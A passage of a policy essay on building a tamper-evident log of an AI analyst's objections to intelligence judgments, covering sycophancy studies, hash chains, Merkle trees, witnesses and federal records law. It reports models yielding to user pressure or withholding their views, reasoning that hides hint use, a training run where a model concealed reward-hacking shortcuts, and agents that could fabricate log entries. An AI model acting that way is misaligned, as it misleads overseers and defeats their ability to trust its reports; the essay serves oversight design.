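| Disposition | Branch chief opened the entry on 4 March at 15:20 and rejected it at 15:31: "This source has been reliable on four earlier shipments, 30 percent is too low." |

The sources field needs one list of what the model could search and another of what it read, because a model usually searches a large collection and reads only a few of the results. A model that had access to the report on the turbine orders but never retrieved it made a different mistake from one that had no access. The entry should also note any report that the human had and the model did not, since this can be a good reason to overrule the model, as managers claimed in Brian Jones's case.

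The version number alone does not identify the system that objected, because a model's performance can depend heavily on its reasoning setting. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Luna solved 24.4 percent of a set of hard logic puzzles on the first attempt with reasoning switched off, and 98.1 percent at maximum reasoning effort. An investigator who knew only the model's name could not tell which configuration had produced the objection.

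A paraphrase of the instructions, such as "asked the model to check the draft", would also lose details of wording that can affect whether the model agrees. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how 106 language models respond to small changes in wording. The models responded more cautiously when a user sought agreement by asking "right?", but agreed with the same preference when the user stated it plainly. They also agreed more when the user sounded unsure.

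The log should automatically record an objection's disposition as "left unanswered" if the agency publishes before anyone responds. Otherwise the entry would depend on an official reporting his own failure to respond. It would also help if the human analyst entered her own probability, because "likely" spans 25 percentage points and anyone who later wants to score the two judgments would have to guess which part of the range she meant.

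### Asking before the model sees the draft

The table gives two probabilities because language models tend to adopt the views of the people they are answering, which researchers call sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured it in eight models with reasoning switched off. They asked each model 200 questions in four-turn conversations. The user asked the question in the first turn and pushed for a particular answer in the next three. That answer was wrong whenever the question had a right one. Two other AI models graded the 103,939 replies, and human annotators agreed with the graders' shared verdict on 118 of 120 sampled replies.

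On easily checked facts, the models had adopted the user's wrong answer by the last turn in only 1.3 percent of conversations. On the hard puzzles, where refuting the answer meant combining at least four clues, they adopted it in 29.7 percent, and in 48 percent when refutation took 12 or 16 clues. This was mostly because they couldn't work out the right answer. They adopted the wrong one on 3.5 percent of the hard puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5 percent of those they could not. Yang and colleagues ran two of the models again at maximum reasoning, and neither adopted the wrong answer on any puzzle.

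Extra reasoning may not help as much with the shipment. The puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, whereas eleven reports with one source on the missile link cannot establish what a buyer intends. The experiment's questions about quantities that nobody has measured are probably the closest match to the shipment. On those questions, the models accepted the user's figure in 8 percent of conversations overall, but one model did so in 35.6 percent and two never did, so an agency would have to test the model it uses. The conversations were scripted and the models had no standing instructions, so an AI analyst inside an agency's software could behave better or worse.

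An official can change a model's answer without arguing well. In Yang and colleagues' tests, plain repetition worked slightly better than logical fallacies or emotional appeals, and 84 percent of the final concessions first appeared after the first push. For short factual answers, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the answer the user states, according to *Not One Belief* (2026). Seeing "likely" in a draft could have much the same effect, although none of these experiments used intelligence drafts.

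A model may also reach a view and not express it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked seven models to judge people's accounts of their own conduct, first independently and then in a reply to the person. All seven gave significantly different verdicts in the two settings. Models that had judged a person in the wrong often did not tell them so.

The agency should therefore ask for the model's probability before showing it the draft, log the answer, and then ask again with the draft in view. The first question should not reveal the draft's conclusion. "Is this fibre for missiles?" suggests one, so it would be better to ask for the probability of each plausible use. Somebody has to turn each judgment in a draft into a neutral question, which takes some work.

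If the model's answer changes after it sees the draft, it may have yielded, or it may have found a good argument that it had missed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found one model that reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, and another that changed its answer without recalculating. It also found that a change of answer means little without a baseline. In the shipment case, the agency could get a baseline by asking a second time without showing the draft. If the model stays at 30 percent, the rise to 35 probably came from the draft. The agency could then show the draft's argument with the word "likely" removed, to see whether the argument or the conclusion moved the figure.

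Reviewers can also pressure a model into weakening an objection after it has made one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 percent when the user asserted a false counterclaim. Such challenges seem to do little good. In *Not One Belief*, empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones, but neither challenging the model nor asking again corrected its wrong answers. If a reviewer questions the 30 percent figure and the model retreats to 55 percent, the log should keep both figures and the reviewer's words, because the final answer alone would make it look as if the model had agreed all along.

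### How many runs make a stable objection

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question might produce an estimate of 30 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next. Because a single objection could be an accident, the remedy is to ask several times in separate sessions and record every answer.

Suppose a model objects to a judgment with some fixed probability *p* on each run. The chance that it objects in all of *n* independent runs is *pⁿ*. If it does object every time, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on *p* is the value at which *pⁿ* equals 0.05, which is 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is 55 percent for five runs, 74 percent for ten and 86 percent for twenty. Ten runs are probably enough for an objection as clear as that in the shipment case, where every answer was at least 20 points below "likely".

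A mixed result is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues counted a puzzle as solvable for the model if it answered correctly in at least 80 percent of the other conversations about it, and as unsolvable if it did so in 20 percent or less. They left out everything in between. An agency could borrow the 80 percent cutoff for a "stable" objection, but it should also log the in-between cases, which a reviewer can most easily reverse. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model was close to undecided than when it was certain.

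Repeated runs show only whether the model is consistent. A model that knows nothing about wind turbines could make the same mistake ten times. The log has to include every run, because otherwise an analyst could repeat the check until the model agreed and file only that answer.

### What the model's stated reasons are worth

The entry for the shipment gives two reasons for the 30 percent. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator might expect this text to show how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions that the model used it.

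*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used the hint "I think the answer is", followed by the correct answer and "but I'm not sure". The study collected cases in which a model had answered wrongly without the hint and correctly with it, so the hint had evidently made the difference. It then discarded the cases in which the written reasoning referred to the hint or the user, but there were only three. In the rest, the reasoning looked like the model's own working.

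Even a mention of the hint may not be enough. *Lie to Me* (2026) had three other AI models judge whether the written reasoning depended on the hint to reach the answer. Reasoning that mentioned the hint only to question it or check it independently did not pass. By the same standard, an AI analyst that writes "the draft assesses this as likely" has not shown whether the draft influenced it.

Training can make the written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without properly doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less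 frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

This was one small run on a model that Google did not release, and it concerned shortcuts rather than disagreements. But an agency could unintentionally create a similar pressure if it used the dispositions in the log to train the next version of its AI analyst, rewarding objections that reviewers accepted and penalizing those they rejected. The model might learn which objections reviewers dislike and stop recording them, and the drop in objections would look like better agreement. The agency should keep dispositions out of training, or at least note in each entry whether the model had been trained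 on earlier dispositions.

An investigator can check the model's stated reasons against the reports, and can also test whether those reasons influenced its estimate by changing its input. Suppose the agency runs the shipment question again without the reports of earlier turbine orders. If the estimate rises from 30 to 50 percent, those reports influenced it. If it stays at 30, the stated reason made no difference. The agency could run this test for each main source when the model first objects and attach the results to the entry.

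### Whether to keep the model

Two years after the shipment, the investigator may want to run tests that nobody thought of at the time, such as checking whether the model's answer would have changed if the single source had been described as less reliable. She would need the original model, its settings and instructions, and the reports as they stood in March. A newer version under the same name could give a different answer, which would show her little about the original.

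Keeping all this is easiest if the agency runs the model on its own machines. If a company hosts it, the agency would need a contract requiring the company to store the old version and make it available on request. The cost of keeping every version of every model is hard to justify. A reasonable compromise might be to preserve any version that made a stable objection to a published judgment, and to rely on saved runs and source tests for the rest.

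A preserved model is also an unreliable source on why it objected. It has no memory of the review in March, so if the investigator asks for its reasons, it will generate a new explanation. It may also agree with whatever her question suggests, especially if she mentions the wind farm. She would learn more by repeating the original question with one input changed.

### Finding gaps by counting

Some objections will not reach the log, because the software crashed, somebody used the AI analyst in an ordinary chat window, or a manager kept the draft from the AI analyst. Hashing can show that someone has changed an entry, but not that the agency failed to make one. To detect that, the agency has to compare the log with counts from other systems.

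The comparison works only if every review leaves an entry, whether the AI analyst objected or agreed. Suppose an agency runs each question ten times before the model sees the draft and ten times after, and each paper has one main judgment. The figures for March might be as follows.

| Count | Where it comes from | March |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | Publication system | 240 |
| Published papers that the AI analyst reviewed | Drafting software | 205 |
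| Runs completed | Server that hosts the model | 4,260 |
| Papers with an entry | Log | 198 (31 disagreements, 167 agreements) |

Seven reviewed papers have no log entry. The 198 logged papers account for 3,960 runs, which leaves 300 runs missing from the log. The seven missing papers would account for 140 of these. The other 160 amount to eight complete reviews that somebody ran and did not record, perhaps to test the software or because an analyst disliked the first result and tried again.

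The agency also published 35 papers that the AI analyst never reviewed. Many may have been routine updates. But if 14 came from the office that covers missiles, and that office had sent all its drafts for review until January, an inspector would want to know what changed. The log would show only that objections about missiles had stopped.

Agencies could report such figures in the annual status report that Directive 203 already requires them to send ODNI. The directive also requires each agency to evaluate its own papers. Section 603 would add metrics on how well each agency follows the standards, and the agency's head would use them to inform Congress.

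The counts need to come from systems that different people control, since an official who runs both the log and the drafting software could make the counts match. The counts also miss papers that were never published, including any draft a supervisor dropped because of the AI analyst's objection, so the log loses some of the cases in which the objection had the most effect. The agency should therefore count drafts from the moment an analyst opens them. Even then, matching totals would not reveal that somebody had entered "agreed" for a review in which the model objected. To find that, an inspector would have to compare a sample of entries with the model's saved output.

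## Making later changes detectable

Somebody may later want the shipment entry changed or removed from the log. A database administrator could edit that entry alone, changing the AI analyst's 30 percent to 60. An official could order the administrator to delete a whole batch of entries, such as every objection to missile papers that spring. The agency could also keep two versions of the log and show the inspector general the one without the embarrassing entries.

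Passwords do little against people who already have access, or who can give orders to those who do. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) offers a better starting point. It assumes that whoever runs the log may be dishonest and aims only to make tampering detectable, which means that an outsider has to check the log.

### Hashes and hash chains

SHA-256, the hash function in most current designs, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. If an outsider holds the hash of the shipment entry, an investigator can hash the entry again two years later and compare the two hashes to see whether the entry has changed.

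A list of hashes kept inside the agency is no safer than the log itself, and sending out a hash for every entry would be inconvenient. In a hash chain, one hash covers all the entries so far. Each new hash is computed from the previous hash and the new entry: *Cᵢ* = H(*Cᵢ₋₁* ‖ *Xᵢ*), where *Xᵢ* is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. If the administrator edits entry 2 or removes a batch of entries, the chain stops matching at that point.

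But the administrator can hide a change by recomputing all the later hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that a logging system for AI agents took about 48 microseconds to record and chain one entry in tests. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take under a minute. Changing the newest entry requires no rebuilding, because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the last entry.

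A hash chain that has been rebuilt after a change is internally consistent, so the change can be detected only by comparing the chain with a hash that someone else has kept. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges this limitation in its own chain and lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage.

### A tree of four entries

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that an outsider can check one entry without processing all the others. In a toy version small enough to work by hand, the log has four entries, each holding only the AI analyst's probability: 70, 30, 15 and 80. The hash of an entry x is the last two digits of 7x + 1. The combined hash of a left hash L and a right hash R is the last two digits of 3L + 7R + 2.

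| Hash of | Calculation for the original log | Original | Entry 2 changed to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 7 × 70 + 1 = 491 | 91 | 91 |
| Entry 2 | 7 × 30 + 1 = 211 | 11 | **21** |
| Entry 3 | 7 × 15 + 1 = 106 | 06 | 06 |
| Entry 4 | 7 × 80 + 1 = 561 | 61 | 61 |
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 91 + 7 × 11 + 2 = 352 | 52 | **22** |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 6 + 7 × 61 + 2 = 447 | 47 | 47 |
| All four (the root) | 3 × 52 + 7 × 47 + 2 = 487 | 87 | **97** |

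Changing entry 2 changes its own hash, the hash above it and the root. Anyone who wrote down the old root, 87, will notice that it is now 97.

Someone who holds the root can also confirm that entry 2 is in the log without reading the other entries. She hashes entry 2, which is 30, herself and gets 11. The agency gives her 91, the hash of entry 1, and 47, the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. Combining 91 with 11 gives 52, and combining 52 with 47 gives 87, which matches the root. The two hashes the agency supplied are called an inclusion proof.

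The toy hash offers no security, because an administrator who changes entry 2 to 60 can restore the root to 87 by also changing entry 1 from 70 to 0. No known method can find such a compensating change for SHA-256.

The toy uses one formula for entries and another for pairs. Real trees need a similar distinction, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a kind of public log that web browsers rely on. Its tree adds a 0 byte to the front of each entry and a 1 byte to the front of each pair before hashing. The tree also works when the number of entries is not a power of two. With seven entries, the first four form one branch and the last three form the other.

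### Checkpoints and consistency proofs

A log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) has 20 levels of combined hashes above the entries. An inclusion proof needs one hash per level, which makes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The same check on a hash chain would need about half a million hashes on average, or 17 megabytes. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach give sizes of about 3 kilobytes for the inclusion proof and 800 megabytes for the hash chain.

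One agency's log of AI objections would grow slowly. An office that completed 4,260 runs a month, like the one in the March example, would take 20 years to reach a million entries even if it logged each run separately. At such low volumes, Crosby and Wallach consider a hash chain workable. The tree needs few extra resources to run, though, and its short proofs are convenient to carry out of a classified building.

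At regular intervals the agency signs a checkpoint containing the log's size, its root and the time. It signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Each checkpoint takes little more than 100 bytes. Once the agency has issued a signed checkpoint, it cannot plausibly deny having done so.

A witness keeps the latest checkpoint and checks that each new one extends it. Suppose the witness in the toy example received a checkpoint when the log had two entries and the root was 52. When the log reaches four entries, the agency sends the new root, 87, and one other hash, 47. The witness combines the stored 52 with 47, gets 87, and knows that the first two entries have not changed. If the administrator had altered entry 2 after the first checkpoint, the new root would be 97. With a real hash function, nobody could find a value that combines with 52 to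 produce that root.

This is a consistency proof. It gets longer when the older log stopped partway through a branch. In Laurie and colleagues' worked example, going from three entries to seven takes four hashes. They show that the proof for a log of *n* entries never needs more than ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For the million-entry log, the maximum is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Consistency proofs expose both the edited entry and the missing batch, as long as a witness received a checkpoint covering those entries before the change. They do not expose parallel logs, where the agency sends checkpoints from one version to the inspector general and from another to a congressional committee, because each witness sees an unbroken sequence. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave the remedy outside their specification. Crosby and Wallach suggest that witnesses compare their checkpoints,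 or that the operator publish checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, parallel logs went undetected until the testers compared them with roots stored elsewhere.

### Where the ideas come from

These methods began as a way to date documents. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted a digital equivalent of a scientist's notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert something later. In their first scheme, a client sends a time-stamping service only the hash of a document, so the service never sees the text. The service includes details of the previous request in each certificate it signs. It cannot insert a back-dated document later, because other clients already hold the certificates that would have to mention it. The one remaining loophole was to invent a chain of certificates long enough to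 exhaust the most suspicious checker.

In their second scheme, several other clients sign each time-stamp. The document's hash selects these clients at random, so a cheat cannot choose who signs. If half of all clients were corrupt and each time-stamp needed 40 signatures, a cheat would have to try about a trillion documents to find one that selected only accomplices. An agency will never have 40 witnesses, but the principle of using several who are unlikely to conspire still applies.

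Haber and Stornetta cautioned that a time-stamp is generally evidence only that nobody has back-dated a document. In the shipment case, the investigator most needs that evidence, since it would rule out an objection written after the news about the wind farm. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times. A printed hash is hard to change unnoticed because nobody can recall and alter every copy of a newspaper.

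*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to detect tampering with a log when an attacker takes over the machine that keeps it. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to get the next one, and destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in cannot recover the earlier keys, so he cannot forge earlier entries. He can delete them, but the deletion will show when the machine next reports to a second, trusted machine. The method does not protect entries made after the break-in.

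This method protects better against a hacked server than against a dishonest agency. The trusted machine knows the first key and can compute all the others, so whoever controls that machine can forge the log. Crosby and Wallach treated the operator as untrustworthy from the start. They also insisted that someone must carry out the checks, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever examine a given checkpoint can alter the entries it covers undetected.

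Certificate Transparency brought Merkle tree logs into wide use. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and the companies that issue them have sometimes given one to the wrong party. Public logs of all certificates let a website's owner notice when this happens. The first specification, RFC 6962 (2013), was replaced by Laurie and colleagues' RFC 9162, which still has the official status "experimental".

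An agency could borrow two features of certificate logs. The log returns a signed receipt for each certificate submitted, and if it later cannot produce the entry, the receipt is evidence against the operator. The AI analyst's software could keep such receipts for its objections. The specification also expects browsers to refuse certificates that are not in a log, which forces issuers to log them. An agency's publication system could refuse to release a paper without an inclusion proof for the AI analyst's review. This check would have caught the seven reviewed papers in March that had no entry, but not the drafts the agency never published.

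### Proposals for AI agents

Several recent designs apply these methods to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending e-mail. *Right to History* (2026) uses the Certificate Transparency model to record what an agent does on a computer. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature and an outside time-stamp, and adds a Merkle tree log. It describes its signing methods as established practice. None of these designs is meant for intelligence analysis, but their overhead gives some idea of what an agency could expect. Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers one at a time to a log of 10,000 simulated actions.

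| Log | Median time per entry (microseconds) | Storage per entry (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 |
| With structured fields | 6.0 | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 |
| With signed roots for outside storage | 47.6 | 512 |

The full system therefore took about 27 microseconds longer and used 240 bytes more per entry than the plain log. Every hundredth entry took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the system then built and signed a tree. At 512 bytes per entry, the office's 4,260 runs in March would occupy 2.2 megabytes, not counting the drafts and the model's output.

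These results come from the designers' own prototype on one computer, but other measurements also suggest that the computation required is no obstacle. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), which concerns small networked devices, reports a rate of more than 130,000 records a second using under 5 megabytes of memory.

Bindschaedler and colleagues store their roots on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap one. They intend this for organizations that have not agreed on a neutral party, and accept that other methods may be cheaper and simpler for those that have. An agency with an inspector general and two oversight committees already has candidates for the neutral party.

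Two individuals have proposed standard formats as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They expire after six months and are not standards. Sharif (2026) published the current version of *Agent Audit Trail* in August. The IETF's page for the earlier version lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream.

Parts of Sharif's format would suit an AI analyst. It has a field for a human override, with the reason and what the system would otherwise have done, which is close to a disposition. It also requires the system to record certain decisions before anyone acts on them. But the format starts a new chain for each session, so no one could tell from the chains alone that an entire session had been deleted. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system, and an agency would have to require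 this.

The other draft, *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), has a more serious gap. Its hash covers seven fields, including the action's time, tool and cost, but not its inputs or outputs. If an agency used the format for the shipment, an administrator could change 30 percent to 60 percent in the output and the chain would still pass verification. The draft expires in September 2026.

A draft from an IETF working group has more weight, though it is also unfinished. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes the draft's rule that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". The paper also lists ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, as a final draft in September 2026. An agency building a log now would do better to take its tree and proofs from RFC 9162 and write its own list of fields.

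### Who writes, who signs and who watches

The AI analyst should not write its own log. In an experiment Zhao describes, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. In an agency, the server that hosts the model could write the entries and the drafting software could keep the receipts, with a different office in charge of each.

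Nobody can edit an objection later to add its disposition, so the disposition has to be a new entry that refers to the objection by number and hash. The branch chief's rejection at 15:31 would follow the AI analyst's objection from 10:42. He should sign the rejection with his own key. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend this for human approvals, because otherwise the approver's identity is only a name that somebody typed.

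The office that runs the log can sign the checkpoints. It might sign a false one, but the witnesses are there to catch that. Someone who stole the signing key could also sign a rival checkpoint in the agency's name and start a dispute about which is genuine. The agency could keep the key in a device that signs without revealing it, require two offices to approve any replacement key, and record each replacement in the log. Witnesses should get the public key directly from the agency. In Stone's format, the public key comes with the log it is supposed to authenticate, so an impostor could supply both.

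The choice of witnesses matters more. The agency's records office is the easiest to connect, but it answers to the head of the agency. The inspector general is more independent, can report to Congress, and works inside the agency's secure network. The National Archives is outside the agency but still in the executive branch. A congressional committee is in another branch, but it has a small staff and depends on the agency to send the checkpoints. The committee would handle only signatures and hashes, not the entries themselves, so the agency could not object that witnessing exposes its sources.

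It would be reasonable to use all four witnesses and accept a checkpoint only when at least three have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would then need six signatures, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. If two signatures were enough, the agency could get one version signed by two witnesses and a conflicting version signed by the other two, without any witness doing anything wrong.

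A witness with only a root can tell that something changed but not where. The inspector general could also keep the hash of every entry, which would identify the altered one. The hashes for a million entries take up about 34 megabytes and contain none of the entries' text. They would also help distinguish tampering from disk damage, which can make the same checks fail.

### When and how checkpoints leave

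Until a checkpoint reaches the witnesses, the agency can rewrite anything logged since the last one. If it sent checkpoints only at midnight, an official could remove both the shipment objection and the rejection that evening. With hourly checkpoints, the objection would be safe from 11:00, 18 minutes after the AI analyst made it. An agency could also deliberately withhold a checkpoint, so the witnesses should expect one on schedule even when the log has no new entries, and ask questions if it is late.

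The agency could also print the latest checkpoint in every finished paper. In the March example, it published 240 papers, so this would spread about eight checkpoints a day among readers who have no reason to coordinate. If the published shipment paper carried a checkpoint that covered the objection, the investigator would also know that the objection was in the log before the paper came out.

Most of this can happen on classified networks, since the inspector general and the committees already handle classified material. A checkpoint needs to cross to an unclassified system only if a witness works on one or the agency wants to publish the checkpoint, and it can cross only if classification rules let a hash leave. In the closest precedent, Schneier and Kelsey describe versions of their method for machines without a network connection. In one version, couriers carry the messages on diskettes.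 In another, somebody reads a shortened, 20-digit hash over the telephone.

Twenty digits are too few for this purpose. They allow 10²⁰ values, but a forger who prepares many variants of two logs needs only about 10¹⁰ attempts to find a pair with the same hash, which one computer can manage. Schneier and Kelsey concede that the short version does not resist this attack. A full SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters in hexadecimal, which a clerk can type once a day or carry on paper.

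For hourly checkpoints, the agency would need an automatic filter that lets out only messages of a fixed length and format. Security officers may worry that corrupted software could disguise secrets as a hash, since hashes look random. A second computer on the classified side could check for this by recomputing the root before releasing it.

### Salts and separate text

A hash hides an entry's text only if the text is too long and unpredictable to guess. If an entry records only a probability in whole percent and one of three dispositions, there are 101 × 3 = 303 possible entries, and anyone with the hash can instantly hash them all and find the match. Inclusion proofs make this a risk because they reveal other entries' hashes. In the toy example, the person checking entry 2 received the hash of entry 1, an entry she may not be cleared to read.

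To keep readers from confirming guesses about an entry's text, the software adds a random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing. If each entry has a different 32-byte salt, a reader who guesses "30 percent, rejected" cannot confirm the guess without also guessing the salt. The agency stores the salt with the text and gives both to people entitled to read the entry. Sharif's draft uses unsalted hashes and asserts that nobody can recover the text from them, which is wrong for texts this short.

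Salting and hashing each field separately would be better still. The agency could then show an inspector the probability and disposition while withholding the list of sources, and she could still check that what she saw was genuine.

The tree should hold only these hashes, and the text should be stored separately. The agency can then delete an entry's text and salt while leaving its hash in place. If the text were in the tree, the agency could not destroy it, even lawfully, without breaking the proofs. *aiAuthZ* works this way. It erases the encrypted text of old entries and records the erasure in the chain, which still passes its checks. An agency could require each such record to name the official and the disposal rule, so that any text missing without a record would be noticeable.

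Sharif's draft replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that contains the reason for deletion and a copy of the old hash. The chain no longer matches at that point, and the checker has to accept the copied hash. Since the chain covers only the original record, somebody could later change the reason on the tombstone undetected. Adding a new entry for the deletion avoids this problem.

Destroying a key makes encrypted text permanently unreadable only if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each entry from one key per batch, so an operator can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand. But anyone who holds the batch key can recreate every entry's key, so an entry remains recoverable after its own key is deleted, as long as the batch key survives.

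Crosby and Wallach add a way to prove that a clean-up removed only entries the agency was allowed to delete. The software marks each entry that the agency must keep, and a combined hash carries the mark if any entry below it does. The agency can then discard unmarked branches and prove that they contained no marked entries. Objections to published judgments could carry such a mark. The proof does not establish that the right entries were marked, so a witness should check the mark when the entry is new.

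### What the checks leave open

A log that passes every check may still lack objections that nobody entered, so the agency needs the counts from other systems. According to Stone's draft, a malicious agent could also fabricate actions and produce a valid chain, and it could record a false "agreed" in the same way. The stated times are only as reliable as the clock that supplied them. Checkpoints limit this error, since an entry missing from the 10:00 checkpoint but present in the 11:00 one must have been added between them.

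The hash function may also become less secure over time. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, and researchers later produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An agency that keeps its log for decades will have to rehash the old entries with a newer function while the old function is still secure, and send the new root to the witnesses.

A hash cannot restore deleted text. If the only copy of the shipment objection disappears, the investigator will know that the log held an entry in that position and roughly when it was added, but not what it said. The agency therefore needs more than one office to keep its own copy of the text. If a printout turns up later, the investigator can hash it to test whether it is genuine, provided the salt has also survived.

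## Deciding whether the log is a federal record and how long to keep it

Hashes can show that somebody destroyed the text of an objection, but whether the agency was entitled to destroy it depends mainly on the Federal Records Act. An agency may destroy a federal record only when a schedule approved by the National Archives allows it, though it can delete anything else at any time.

Information must meet two conditions to be a record under section 3301 of title 44 of the US Code. An agency must have made or received it, in any format, under federal law or in the course of public business. It must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of the government's "organization, functions, policies, decisions, procedures, operations, or other activities" or because the data in it are informative. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can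 determine whether something is a record, and that determination binds every agency, according to the official text on govinfo.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies the definition to prompts, outputs and logs. Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on 21 August. It lists six circumstances that count towards record status:

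- the agency used the material in official business
- it relied on the material in a decision
- staff circulated it
- it became part of the agency's systems
- the agency controlled it
- the agency has some other business or legal reason to keep it

The Archives does not rank these, and it leaves each agency with "principal responsibility" for the answer.

### The shipment under three sets of facts

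Suppose the AI analyst's 30 percent appears in a side panel, and the human analyst reads it, disagrees and closes the panel. The software stores the exchange in what the National Archives calls an audit trail, and nobody copies it anywhere else. In the nearest example in the guidance, an employee asks an AI system some early questions for a white paper with the audit trail switched on, then changes her topic and uses none of the answers. The Archives considers that material probably not a record. It takes the same view of AI results that an agency "does not act upon". An ignored objection fits that description, so an agency's duty to keep what its AI analyst wrote weakens the more it ignores the analyst.

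The shipment differs from the white paper. If the agency requires the AI analyst to check every draft, the objection came from an official step in the review, even though the human rejected it. If the software runs on the agency's own servers, the agency controls the material. A lawyer could argue either side, but based on the guidance alone, the objection is probably not a record.

A disagreement that arises in drafting is even less protected. If the AI analyst wrote "30 percent" in the first draft and the human changed it to "likely" before showing anyone, the first draft is an uncirculated preliminary draft, which the Archives lists as an example of a non-record.

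In the second version of the facts, the objection goes to the drafting team. The branch chief opens it, rejects it and gives his reason. Staff have now circulated the objection and used it in deciding what to publish. The Archives also says AI outputs are likely to be records when an agency saves them in one of its systems and uses them for official business. The objection and the chief's answer are therefore probably both records.

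In the third version, an investigator copies the audit trail into her case file two years later. In a close parallel from the guidance, a security department captures an employee's audit trail to investigate misuse of resources, and the captured trail becomes a record. The shipment objection would also become a record, but only if it still existed, and nobody would have had to keep it during the two years before the inquiry.

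### Why storing an audit trail is not enough

The National Archives says that "mere retention" of an audit trail inside an AI system does not make it a record. This follows from the second step of the definition, because software stores a great deal automatically, whether or not anyone has judged it worth preserving as evidence. Treating every stored exchange as a record would also be impractical. Agencies would need an approved schedule before they could delete even a question about spelling, and more than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

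That reasoning suits a trail that software produces as a by-product, but not a log that an agency builds on purpose, with witnesses outside the office and a rule that officials must answer each objection. The eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) defines "preserved" to include any method of "systematically maintaining" material. A log of AI objections systematically maintains them, and its purpose is to provide evidence of how the agency reached its decisions. It would therefore almost certainly be a federal record from the first entry, whether or not an inquiry followed. Objections at agencies that have no such log are harder to classify.

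For those, the most useful rule is section 1222.12(c) of the regulation, which covers working files. Drafts, rough notes and similar materials are records if they were circulated or made available to employees other than their creator for an official purpose, such as comment or approval. They must also contain unique information, "such as substantive annotations or comments", that helps explain how the agency made and carried out its basic policies, decisions or actions.

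The objection that reached the drafting team seems to meet both conditions. The branch chief saw it while approving the draft, and it contains two points the published paper omits: that the missile link rests on a single source, and that the buyer had ordered turbines before.

The rule is less clear about an objection that only one analyst saw, because neither the regulation nor the guidance establishes who created it. If the human analyst created it by running the software, she has not circulated it. If the AI analyst created it, the software made it available to an employee other than its creator as soon as the human analyst read it. The second reading would also cover the side panel, but it is a stretch because the regulation defines making a record as something agency personnel do, and an AI system is not personnel.

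An agency could also argue that a paper on one shipment does not concern "basic" policies or decisions. An undated guide to working papers from Washington Headquarters Services, which supports the Defense Department, advises keeping drafts with substantive comments when they concern "high-level" decisions, but allows staff to discard drafts about routine operations. The regulation does not require a decision to be high-level. Still, an official clearing out files in April might in good faith consider the shipment paper routine, because its importance would become clear only after the United States acted on it.

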